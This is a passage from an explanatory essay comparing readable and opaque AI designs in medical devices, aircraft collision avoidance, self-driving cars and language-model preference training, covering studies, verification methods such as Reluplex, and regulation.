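The official fees are a small part of what an exempt company saves. In the year to September 2026, the standard fee was about $26,000 for a 510(k) application and $174,000 for De Novo. Tests, documents and delay usually cost more. As an invented example, suppose a company would earn $100,000 a month from its software, and exemption lets it start selling nine months earlier and avoid $500,000 of regulatory work. If writing and displaying the explanations costs $200,000, the exemption is worth $1.2 million. This estimate doesn't count the disadvantage of having no FDA authorisation to show to cautious hospitals or insurers.

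The company gets this return even if nobody reads the explanation, as with Europe's possible exemption for logistic regression. Patients benefit only if doctors use the explanation to catch bad advice.

### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

An experiment at Google tested explanations on the same disease that IDx-DR detects. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, asked ten eye doctors to grade 1,796 photographs. The doctors worked alone, with the model's grades, or with its grades and a heat map. These are their average results for detecting moderate or worse disease:

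| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Model's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Model's grades and heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the model's grades. For patients without retinopathy, doctors who saw heat maps graded less accurately than unaided doctors, perhaps because they took highlighted patches as signs of disease. Both kinds of help also slowed grading. On these results, a company that already shows doctors its model's grades would gain little by adding heat maps.

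Catching bad advice is a harder test and closer to the purpose of the FDA's fourth condition. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably good model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction.

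Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them, but this 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Heat maps appeared to reduce the harm by about 2 points, but this wasn't statistically significant. Even if the effect was real, clinicians using the biased model with heat maps still did much worse than clinicians without AI.

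A written reason can also mislead. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case in which IBM's Watson software recommended a cancer drug meant for patients whose disease had spread to the lymph nodes, although this patient's had not. Watson cited a real study showing that the drug worked, though not for patients like this one. A specialist would notice this mistake at once, but citing a study might make a subtler mistake more convincing.

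Both experiments used heat maps. The FDA's guidance instead calls for information about inputs, evidence and key variables, which doctors may find easier to check against what they know of the patient. The clinicians in the second experiment also judged written cases, with no patient to question or examine. Still, the exemption assumes that doctors who can review the basis for advice won't rely on it too heavily. The FDA's guidance warns that people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, and the heat maps did little to prevent that.

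## Aircraft collision avoidance: lookup tables against neural networks

The FDA could judge IDx-DR from a trial with 900 patients, but aviation regulators can't run a trial of mid-air collisions. They depend on simulations, test flights and close inspection of the software, so a design that engineers can check completely ought to be valuable. The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems provides an unusually direct test of this, because researchers have built one member both as a lookup table and as a set of neural networks.

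### How the table chooses

Large airliners carry a warning system called TCAS. ACAS X is its intended successor, with versions for airliners (ACAS Xa) and drones (ACAS Xu). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of ACAS Xu that handles turns. This part picks one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

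Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers divide each quantity into steps, which gives a grid of 120 million situations. The table holds a score for each of the five options in every situation.

A computer works out the scores before any flight, using dynamic programming. The designers set penalties for bad outcomes, such as near-collisions and needless alerts. The program then works backwards from those outcomes, calculating the expected penalty for each choice in each earlier situation. In flight, the system finds the nearest point on the grid and takes the option with the best score.

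Because sensors are imprecise, the system actually averages the scores over several situations the aircraft might be in. Suppose it puts a 70% weight on situation A and 30% on B, with these invented scores (higher is better):

| Advice | Score in A | Score in B | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −2 | −30 | −10.4 |
| Weak left | −5 | −12 | **−7.1** |
| Strong left | −9 | −6 | −8.1 |

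The system advises a weak left turn, although that is not the best choice in either situation. An engineer can trace the decision with a pocket calculator. Because the table is finite, a program can check every entry and list those that break a given rule.

The table's advantage is that engineers can check all of it, though they can't read it the way they can read a credit scorecard. Nobody can take in 600 million numbers, and a score doesn't show the reasons behind it, which lie in the penalties the designers set and their assumptions about how aircraft move.

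### Forty-five small networks

The table's drawback is that it takes up more than 2 gigabytes of memory, even after the designers shrank it by a factor of 180. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but the certified computers already in aircraft can't, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit.

They first trained a single network to imitate the table. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, and its advice differed from the table's in 2% of situations, but it took 50 times as long to run. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to losing vertical separation. These ran slightly faster than the table but led to more near-collisions.

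To find out why, the researchers plotted the table's scores beside the networks' scores. The table had a band with sharp edges where the designers had added a penalty for ending an alert too early. Neural networks produce continuous functions, so they had blurred the band and made errors elsewhere too. The researchers took the penalty out of the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula. They also retrained the networks to allow for adjustments that the real system makes to the scores in flight. These are the results of 10 million simulated encounters:

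| Per 10,000 encounters | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 6,705 | 5,668 | 6,513 |
| Encounters with reversed advice | 270 | 475 | 314 |
| Alerts broken by a premature all-clear | 969 | 701 | 801 |

Julian and colleagues cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000 with no measurable loss of safety in simulation. The final difference in near-collisions is small enough to be chance, though the networks reversed their advice somewhat more often. They succeeded partly because they could inspect the table the networks were copying, which helped with debugging. Most neural-network projects don't have that benefit.

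### Why simulations weren't enough

Aviation certification usually assumes that a designer can readily explain every aspect of the system, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Nobody can explain a trained neural network in that detail. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). But a network accepts any distance, angle and speed as input, so even millions of simulations leave gaps where it might give terrible advice. Katz and colleagues set out to close some of those gaps with mathematical proof.

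One of the ten properties checked is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" the best score in a particular kind of head-on encounter. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone is flying at at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft at at least 960.

Their program, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample, meaning any input within those ranges for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

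This is possible because each hidden node has only two states. It adds up its inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is negative ("off"). Once every node's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard technique called the simplex method can determine whether they have a solution. For example, consider a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1, and whose output is the sum of two nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Can the output exceed 1?

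- With the first node on and the second off, the output is x, which is at most 1.
- With the first off and the second on, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.
- Both can be on, or both off, only if x is 0, and then the output is 0.

Four combinations therefore settle the question for every possible input. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them as follows:

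1. It looks for a solution to the linear equations while letting nodes temporarily break the on/off rule.
2. It repairs the nodes that break the rule, one at a time.
3. If it has to repair the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node on and one with it off.
4. Throughout, it narrows the range of values each node can take. A node whose input must be positive is on, so it needs no split.

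Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the nodes settled all the others.

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied in just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes per network. Another property took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and four more were unresolved at the time limit. A separate check ran for 11 hours and found an encounter in which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table. The researchers planned to fix this fault by retraining.

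A few days of computing costs little compared with certifying an aircraft computer. But the head-on proof rules out only one glaring error in a small share of possible encounters. At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, when a turn of 3 degrees per second can't help.

### Faster proofs and larger networks

Verifiers have since become much faster, partly because of better hardware. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports results from an annual contest in which tools that completed a typical ACAS Xu check took about 1 to 28 seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list the ACAS Xu networks among the test problems, alongside much larger networks for recognising images.

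Network size remains the main obstacle to verification. In the worst case, each extra node doubles the number of combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Allowing a wider range of inputs can also slow the proof. Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to prove that small changes around one test point couldn't alter the advice, but four hours when they allowed changes ten times as large. Checks on image networks are therefore typically narrow, such as whether any tiny change to one photograph could change its label. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

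### Proved is not the same as readable

A proof doesn't make a network interpretable. After the head-on check, engineers know that the networks won't give the all-clear in that region, but they still can't tell why a network advises left rather than right. By contrast, anyone could read the pneumonia model's asthma term, but nothing guaranteed that the model was safe until somebody noticed the term and changed it.

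Proofs also depend on people choosing the right rules. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten properties on the ACAS Xu tables. The head-on property held everywhere, but four of the others failed on at least one of the five tables (one for each kind of previous advice). Katz and colleagues had intended two of those four for only a single network, so some failures may mean only that the rule doesn't apply so widely. But when a rule and the reference table disagree, a person has to decide which is wrong, because a verifier can't.

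The verifiers can be wrong too. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so its proofs aren't strictly guaranteed to be correct. In 2026 the contest's organisers tightened their rules because the old ones let two tools give opposite answers and both count as correct.

### The tables stayed

The adopted version of ACAS Xu uses tables, not networks. Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as certified and as the exact logic used in operation. They also found a way to shrink them without approximation. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches, and the tables compress well because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice. Here is how the three designs compare, per table:

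| | Storage | Agreement with the table when a turn is needed | Average time per decision (desktop computer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | 100% | 123 microseconds |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 57–70% | 1.6 microseconds |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 100% | 0.5 microseconds |

The low agreement figures come from only five of the 45 networks and may exaggerate the problem. Boniol and colleagues' tables cover about 450 million situations, compared with 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues copied, so some of the disagreement could come from differences between two versions of the table. Not every disagreement is dangerous either, since the final networks had no more near-collisions in simulation than their own table.

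The decision diagram result matters more commercially. All five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, well within the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues thought would fit on existing aircraft computers. If that holds up in real equipment, a manufacturer could save most of the memory and still have a design it can check completely. A serious limitation is that the diagrams store only the winning advice, not the scores, so they can't yet handle encounters with several aircraft at once, which the networks can. They also aren't readable, because they run to about 1.5 million lines of code, and they came only ten years after the first paper on the networks.

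### Aviation rules in 2026

Regulators haven't ruled out neural networks. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that explanations should suit "the safety and operational context" and describe a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs to users, companies and authorities. This is closer to the FDA's conditions for advice that doctors can check than to a requirement that designs be readable.

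Developers must mostly provide other kinds of evidence. They have to show that the system works safely within a declared range of conditions, that its training data represent those conditions, and that it copes with unusual inputs. They must also monitor it in service. EASA suggests that AI tools aviation companies use in their own work may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently checks the output. In that case, a company could use an opaque tool without explaining it.

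Proofs can be part of the evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied formal methods, the family of techniques that includes Reluplex, to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. It concluded that these methods can help meet several key certification objectives. But the network's output goes to maintenance staff on the ground, where a mistake is much easier to catch than in flight.

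The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a less detailed plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. In a presentation on the plan, the FAA (2024) said it would use existing regulation as far as possible and separate "learned" AI, which no longer changes once training ends, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in service. The ACAS Xu networks are learned AI, which is easier to test because the same input always gives the same output. Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency wants to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones before it considers scheduled passenger flights.

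Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet such rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has worked on one since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a "process standard", so it concerns how companies develop and certify AI products, not which kind of model they choose. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE has scheduled some supporting documents for June 2027.

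In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to public comments on its proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. At its conference that month, EASA showed ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries, including one that helps pilots compare options in an emergency or other difficult decision. These were demonstrations, and neither Ryan nor EASA's paper names an approved product or a price for approval. The first paper on the ACAS Xu networks appeared in 2016, and ten years later a company hoping to sell a similar system in Europe was still waiting for final rules.

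## Self-driving cars: separate modules against one trained network

Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Their neural networks are far too large for the proofs that worked on ACAS Xu, so developers have to find faults in other ways. Developers disagree about how much of the system engineers need to be able to read.

In a modular design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects and road features, prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses a path. People can read the messages that pass between these modules. For example, the perception module might output a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right of the car's path and walking left at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction module would then estimate that the person will be in front of the car in about two seconds, and the planning module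 would brake.

In an end-to-end design, a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Training typically compares the network's steering and speed with a human driver's and adjusts all its parameters to reduce the difference. The idea dates to ALVINN, a 1989 project. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described a current version in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He estimated that 30 seconds of video and other data come to about two billion units of input, which the network reduces to two outputs, steering and acceleration.

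The two designs can overlap. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. Engineers can train a network with separate parts end to end.

### Following a missed pedestrian through both designs

Suppose a car passes too close to a pedestrian at night. With a modular system, the engineers start with the recorded messages:

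| What the record shows | Module at fault | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian in the object list | Perception | Retrain the detector on similar images |
| Pedestrian listed, but with the wrong predicted path | Prediction | Retrain on how people move in such places |
| Pedestrian and path both correct | Planning | Change the rule that allowed so narrow a gap |

The record narrows the search, but the detector is usually a neural network itself, so engineers still have to work out why it missed the person. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems to carmakers, uses an AI agent called Meteor for this. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a case in which Meteor suggested that a detector was overlooking people whose legs or heads were hidden, for instance by bulky clothing. To check an explanation like this without anyone having to read the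 detector's internal signals, Meteor searches Mobileye's recordings for images matching phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and tests the detector on them. If the errors are much worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and the images become training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report how much the retraining helped.

A pure end-to-end network gives engineers only the sensor data and the car's actions. They can tell that the car steered too little, but not whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or misjudged the distance. Tesla therefore trains its network to produce extra outputs, including objects, traffic lights, road edges and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. Elluswamy's later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), gives the example of a car that parks too close to another. Engineers can check whether the reconstruction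 put the other car in the wrong place.

These outputs are weaker evidence than messages between modules. A modular planner can't take a pedestrian into account unless it receives a message about them. Tesla's network produces its extra outputs, which Elluswamy calls "auxiliary", alongside the driving commands, so it could show a pedestrian in an extra output and still fail to allow for that person in its steering.

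Elluswamy also described a near miss in which a driver took over because the car had come close to someone walking a dog at night. Engineers replayed the scene in a simulator, a neural network that generates video for all the car's cameras, and newer software gave the pedestrian more room. If the simulator is accurate, the replay shows that the newer software handles that scene. It doesn't show what caused the near miss, so engineers can't be sure which other scenes would trigger the same fault.

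### Why Tesla gave up its planning code

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which still requires driver supervision in most cars, used to rely on hand-written planning code. Elon Musk said during a demonstration that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that", according to InsideEVs. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla switched city driving to a trained network in 2024 and highway driving at the end of September that year.

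Elluswamy said the team had used modules because they were "so much easier to debug", and gave several reasons for abandoning them:

- Programmers couldn't write down what people want from a driver. How early a car should brake depends on the situation, and so does whether it should drive through a puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane.
- Messages between perception and planning lose information. An object list might include a chicken at the roadside without showing that it is about to cross.
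- A single network takes a predictable time to reach each decision, while branching code can take longer in some situations than in others.

He later added that the software drove in China even though Tesla had not trained it on any Chinese data. His evidence was a series of videos, which show what the network can do but not how often it fails or how a modular system would have performed.

In the same demonstration, the car slowed down at a stop sign but did not stop. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that only 0.5% of people stop completely, so a network that imitates people will learn not to. With planning code, engineers can fix this by changing the rule. Tesla did this in February 2022, when American regulators objected to rolling stops and it recalled about 54,000 cars, disabling the feature with a software update. With a trained network, engineers have to remove the rolling stops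 from the training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) argue in *Autonomous decisions* that hand-written code and its bugs have simply moved from the car to the preparation of data, where bugs may be harder to find.

But the end-to-end design can also save staff time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, that it lets a company "reduce staff size and increase velocity", because it needs fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect modules. Stripe's fraud team likewise saved hours by moving to a less readable model. Neither Koopman nor Elluswamy gives figures to show whether the savings exceed the extra time spent on diagnosis.

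Tesla drivers who log how far they travel between critical interventions provide a little evidence on performance before and after the switch. Fortune reported that the distance in cities rose from 21 to 40 miles between two releases, but both already used the network there. On highways, part of an apparent improvement arose because the earlier figure included older builds that still used hand-written code, which suggests that the network did better. However, the drivers were volunteers, and Tesla changed other things between releases.

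### Waymo keeps some readable outputs

Waymo has also given up the most modular design, in which separate small models did jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. So splitting a system into readable pieces can add to engineering costs.

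Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the replacement, a large model with three parts:

1. A fast network combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to locate objects.
2. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can suggest another route even though the lane is clear.
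3. A third network uses both results to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

Waymo trains all three parts together, so an error in the final path can change how the first network represents a pedestrian. The parts communicate through embeddings, which are as hard to read as those in Stripe's payments model. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road in a fixed, readable form.

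Waymo uses these readable outputs to check paths while the car is driving, run simulations efficiently and score the car's driving automatically. Software does most of this work, so the outputs are useful even when no engineer looks at them. Understanding AI explains that engineers who know what was in a scene can also use the outputs to test whether the first network found everything, without testing the whole car.

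Waymo uses a separate safety system to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This system also uses AI, so it is harder to inspect than a short list of rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. He didn't give test results, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour Waymo because of its head start.

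Understanding AI argues that the two companies' designs differ less than either admits. Both train large networks end to end and generate outputs that people can read. The main differences are that Waymo has a separate network for locating objects and uses its readable outputs to check the car's path.

### Mobileye's case for separate components

Mobileye's argument is mainly about how much training data each design needs. A modular system's object list leaves out part of the scene, which limits how well the system can drive. An end-to-end network avoids that limit but needs many more examples to learn which details matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, demonstrated cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples.

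One of their examples is a rare farm vehicle at the side of the road. Suppose, with invented figures, that test cars encounter such a vehicle once every 1,000 hours, but directly ahead only once every 100,000 hours. A detector trained to identify every vehicle gets a useful example every 1,000 hours, while a network trained only on steering and speed may get one only every 100,000 hours, because people drive past a parked tractor without reacting.

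Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that an end-to-end network can get the same benefit if it also learns to output a list of objects. Elluswamy agrees that Tesla's extra outputs can help the network choose the right action. Such outputs may therefore pay for themselves during training, before anyone uses them to find a fault.

Mobileye aims for 10 million hours of driving between failures. If a fleet already averages 1 million hours, and its remaining failures come from 1,000 equally rare situations, engineers must fix 900 of them to reach the target. A million cars driving one hour a day would encounter one failure a day, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that reaching the target would take about three years.

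That is too optimistic, because each repair makes the next failure rarer. The expected time is about 2,300 days, or just over six years. If engineers could diagnose each failure well enough to fix ten related situations at once, they would need only about 230 days. Interpretability could therefore bring a large return, provided the diagnoses are right and the repairs cause no new faults. Any design that allows such diagnoses could bring the same return, including an end-to-end network with good extra outputs.

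In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, the same researchers analyse a simple network that learns from random examples. The number it needs to learn a rare situation is at least roughly

1 / (d × p²)

where p is the probability of the situation and d is the number of values in each input. A situation ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as many examples. The reason is that ordinary driving allows several good choices, and the variation between them drowns out the few rare cases. But the network they analyse has a single hidden layer, and Tesla deliberately searches its fleet's data for rare events. Mobileye, which sells the alternative, accepts that such searches help.

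In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz wrote that nobody had shown that a company could make a driverless car safe just by adding data. By June 2026 Tesla was running driverless taxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Elluswamy. These services weaken the objection, but they don't show that the cars have reached Mobileye's target.

### Cars that write out their reasons

The chip company Nvidia has added readable text to an end-to-end design. Its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes video from several cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. The explanations used in training must link something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. The researchers found that explanations in earlier datasets often gave vague advice to be cautious, cited irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, or referred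 to events that hadn't happened yet.

Nvidia's model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, though the average gain was smaller. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. It took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 2.7 metres. The readable output came with better driving, but Nvidia had to pay for the extra labelling.

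The text may not give the true reason for the action. Nvidia used further training to make the two more consistent, by 37%, so they evidently didn't always match before. Even when they do match, the path might depend on something the text leaves out. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier driving explanations because they weren't tied to the system's intermediate outputs. To check an explanation such as "slowing for the cyclist", an engineer would still have to remove the cyclist from a simulated scene and see whether the car stopped slowing.

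Nvidia's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* promotes these explanations as a way to meet safety standards, but that is a sales claim. Mercedes-Benz extended its partnership with Nvidia in October 2026, and *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that their plans combine Alpamayo with a separate safety system called Halos. The companies evidently don't intend to rely on written explanations alone.

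### What the driving record can show

Waymo has a larger driverless service than Tesla. In September 2026, Waymo operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, but its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg's estimates for each city add up to more than 3,600 Waymo cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The American road-safety regulator estimates that Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis. Tesla also has 1.3 million cars with supervised software.

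| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps prepared in advance | Yes | No |
| Who handles most of the driving risk | The company, with no driver in the car | A driver who must supervise |
| Company's own safety claim | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Twice as safe as manual driving |

Waymo's figure covers 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo (2026) also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Tesla's figure, from Elluswamy, covers more than 10 billion miles. A driver could step in on nearly all of them, so the figure measures the software and the driver together.

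Crash reports are less favourable to Tesla but inconclusive. Companies reported 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Such a count can rise simply because people use the software more. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have grown faster than mileage. But the share of miles driven off highways, where driving is harder, also rose from 36% to 42%. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* lists eight crashes in two months for Tesla's new Cybercab taxis. The four in driverless service happened at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour, so the total alone exaggerates the danger.

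None of these figures isolates the effect of the design. Waymo's better record could come from lidar, maps, its separate safety system, its choice of cities or its longer experience. A fair test would give two systems the same sensors, training data and onboard computer, and require only one of them to produce readable outputs.

Nvidia's comparison comes closer to that, and so does *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which reports that an interpretable model using a single camera beat the leading entries on a public ranking based on the driving simulator CARLA. Both suggest that a car can produce readable outputs without driving worse, at least in simulation, but neither compares a modular system with an end-to-end one.

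The record is even weaker evidence about which approach is faster to develop. Waymo began in 2009, before most of today's methods existed, so the years it took to launch a service can't be blamed on its use of modules. Tesla started its driverless service much later, with better tools and data from a huge fleet of customers' cars.

### What regulators ask for

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell an automated car, and United Nations regulations set many of the conditions. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. The manufacturer must document what the system does and how it handles failures, and let the approval authority audit its safety management. The car must pass tests on tracks and public roads, and record when the system switches on or off and when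 it asks the driver to take over. UN Regulation 171 sets separate conditions for systems like supervised FSD, where the driver remains responsible.

These regulations don't require the network to produce an object list or any other readable output. The UN's vehicle-rules forum has also drawn up broader rules for automated driving, based on a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A company could use separate tests of its perception module as evidence, but it could also use simulations and miles driven.

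Tesla has won approval for its supervised software in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania, according to Elluswamy. So an end-to-end design doesn't keep a company out of the European market, at least while a driver supervises. Mobileye argues that such systems are harder to adapt to different countries' rules. The stop-sign problem supports this, because one country might tolerate a habit that another forbids, and retraining a network takes more work than changing a line of code.

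Companies can sell driving software in the United States without federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and demand recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated or driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

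A company can meet that duty without knowing why the car crashed, and the public often learns little from the report. For example, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla's report confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the public version hides the details (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with other reports. If a manufacturer's records show that perception failed, rivals with the same weakness can't learn from them.

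Readable outputs are more useful once an investigation starts. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes, and the agency has not decided whether to grant the petition. Speed, place and time would be enough to prove the violation, but Tesla's engineers would also need to know whether the car failed to recognise the school zone or recognised it and sped anyway. An extra output for speed limits could help them decide which examples to add to the training data.

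The value of a quick diagnosis depends on who loses money while the fault remains. Suppose a regulator grounds 1,000 robotaxis that each earn $200 a day (an invented figure). Finding the fault a week sooner would save the operator $1.4 million in revenue. A company that sells supervised software to car owners has already been paid and may be able to blame the driver for a crash, so it has less reason to pay for a quick diagnosis, even if the fault is equally dangerous.

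## Finding faults in the training of language models

Tesla's engineers had to change the training data to stop their cars rolling through stop signs. Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other (preference training). Preference training affects how helpful, cautious or long-winded the model is, but it can also teach habits that nobody intended. Inspection tools could save money if they revealed those habits before training or helped engineers find the cause sooner afterwards.

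### How preference training goes wrong

Training on the pairs makes answers like the preferred ones more likely, while a penalty stops the model from changing too much. In theory, the best possible result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where the reward is a single number for how good the answer is, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 80% of the time and complies 20% of the time. If the data reward complying by 1 point more than refusing, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of complying by about 2.7. The model will then comply 40% of the time.

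Preference data may reward compliance by accident. Each pair records which answer was preferred but not why, so training rewards everything that preferred answers tend to have in common. If they are usually more detailed, the model learns to give detail, which refusals rarely contain. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found that unfiltered preference data was biased by the length of the answers. It also found that preference training made the models worse beyond a point that varied by task.

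Developers often discover a side effect of training when a test score falls. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* points out that developers can't tell from the score which of the roughly 260,000 training pairs caused the side effect. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and research, so it has an interest in describing the usual methods as guesswork.

### Predicting what Olmo's data would teach

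In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Goodfire researchers Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects from the data alone. They used Dolci, the preference data that Ai2 built for Olmo 3, and ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that they had fine-tuned on Ai2's example answers.

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers split these up with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. People or another AI model can then try to name what each feature responds to, such as refusals or legal language. The prediction had five steps:

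1. Run both answers of every pair through the model and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
3. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer won.
4. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in the winning answers than in the losing ones, and subtract the same measure for the rest of the data.
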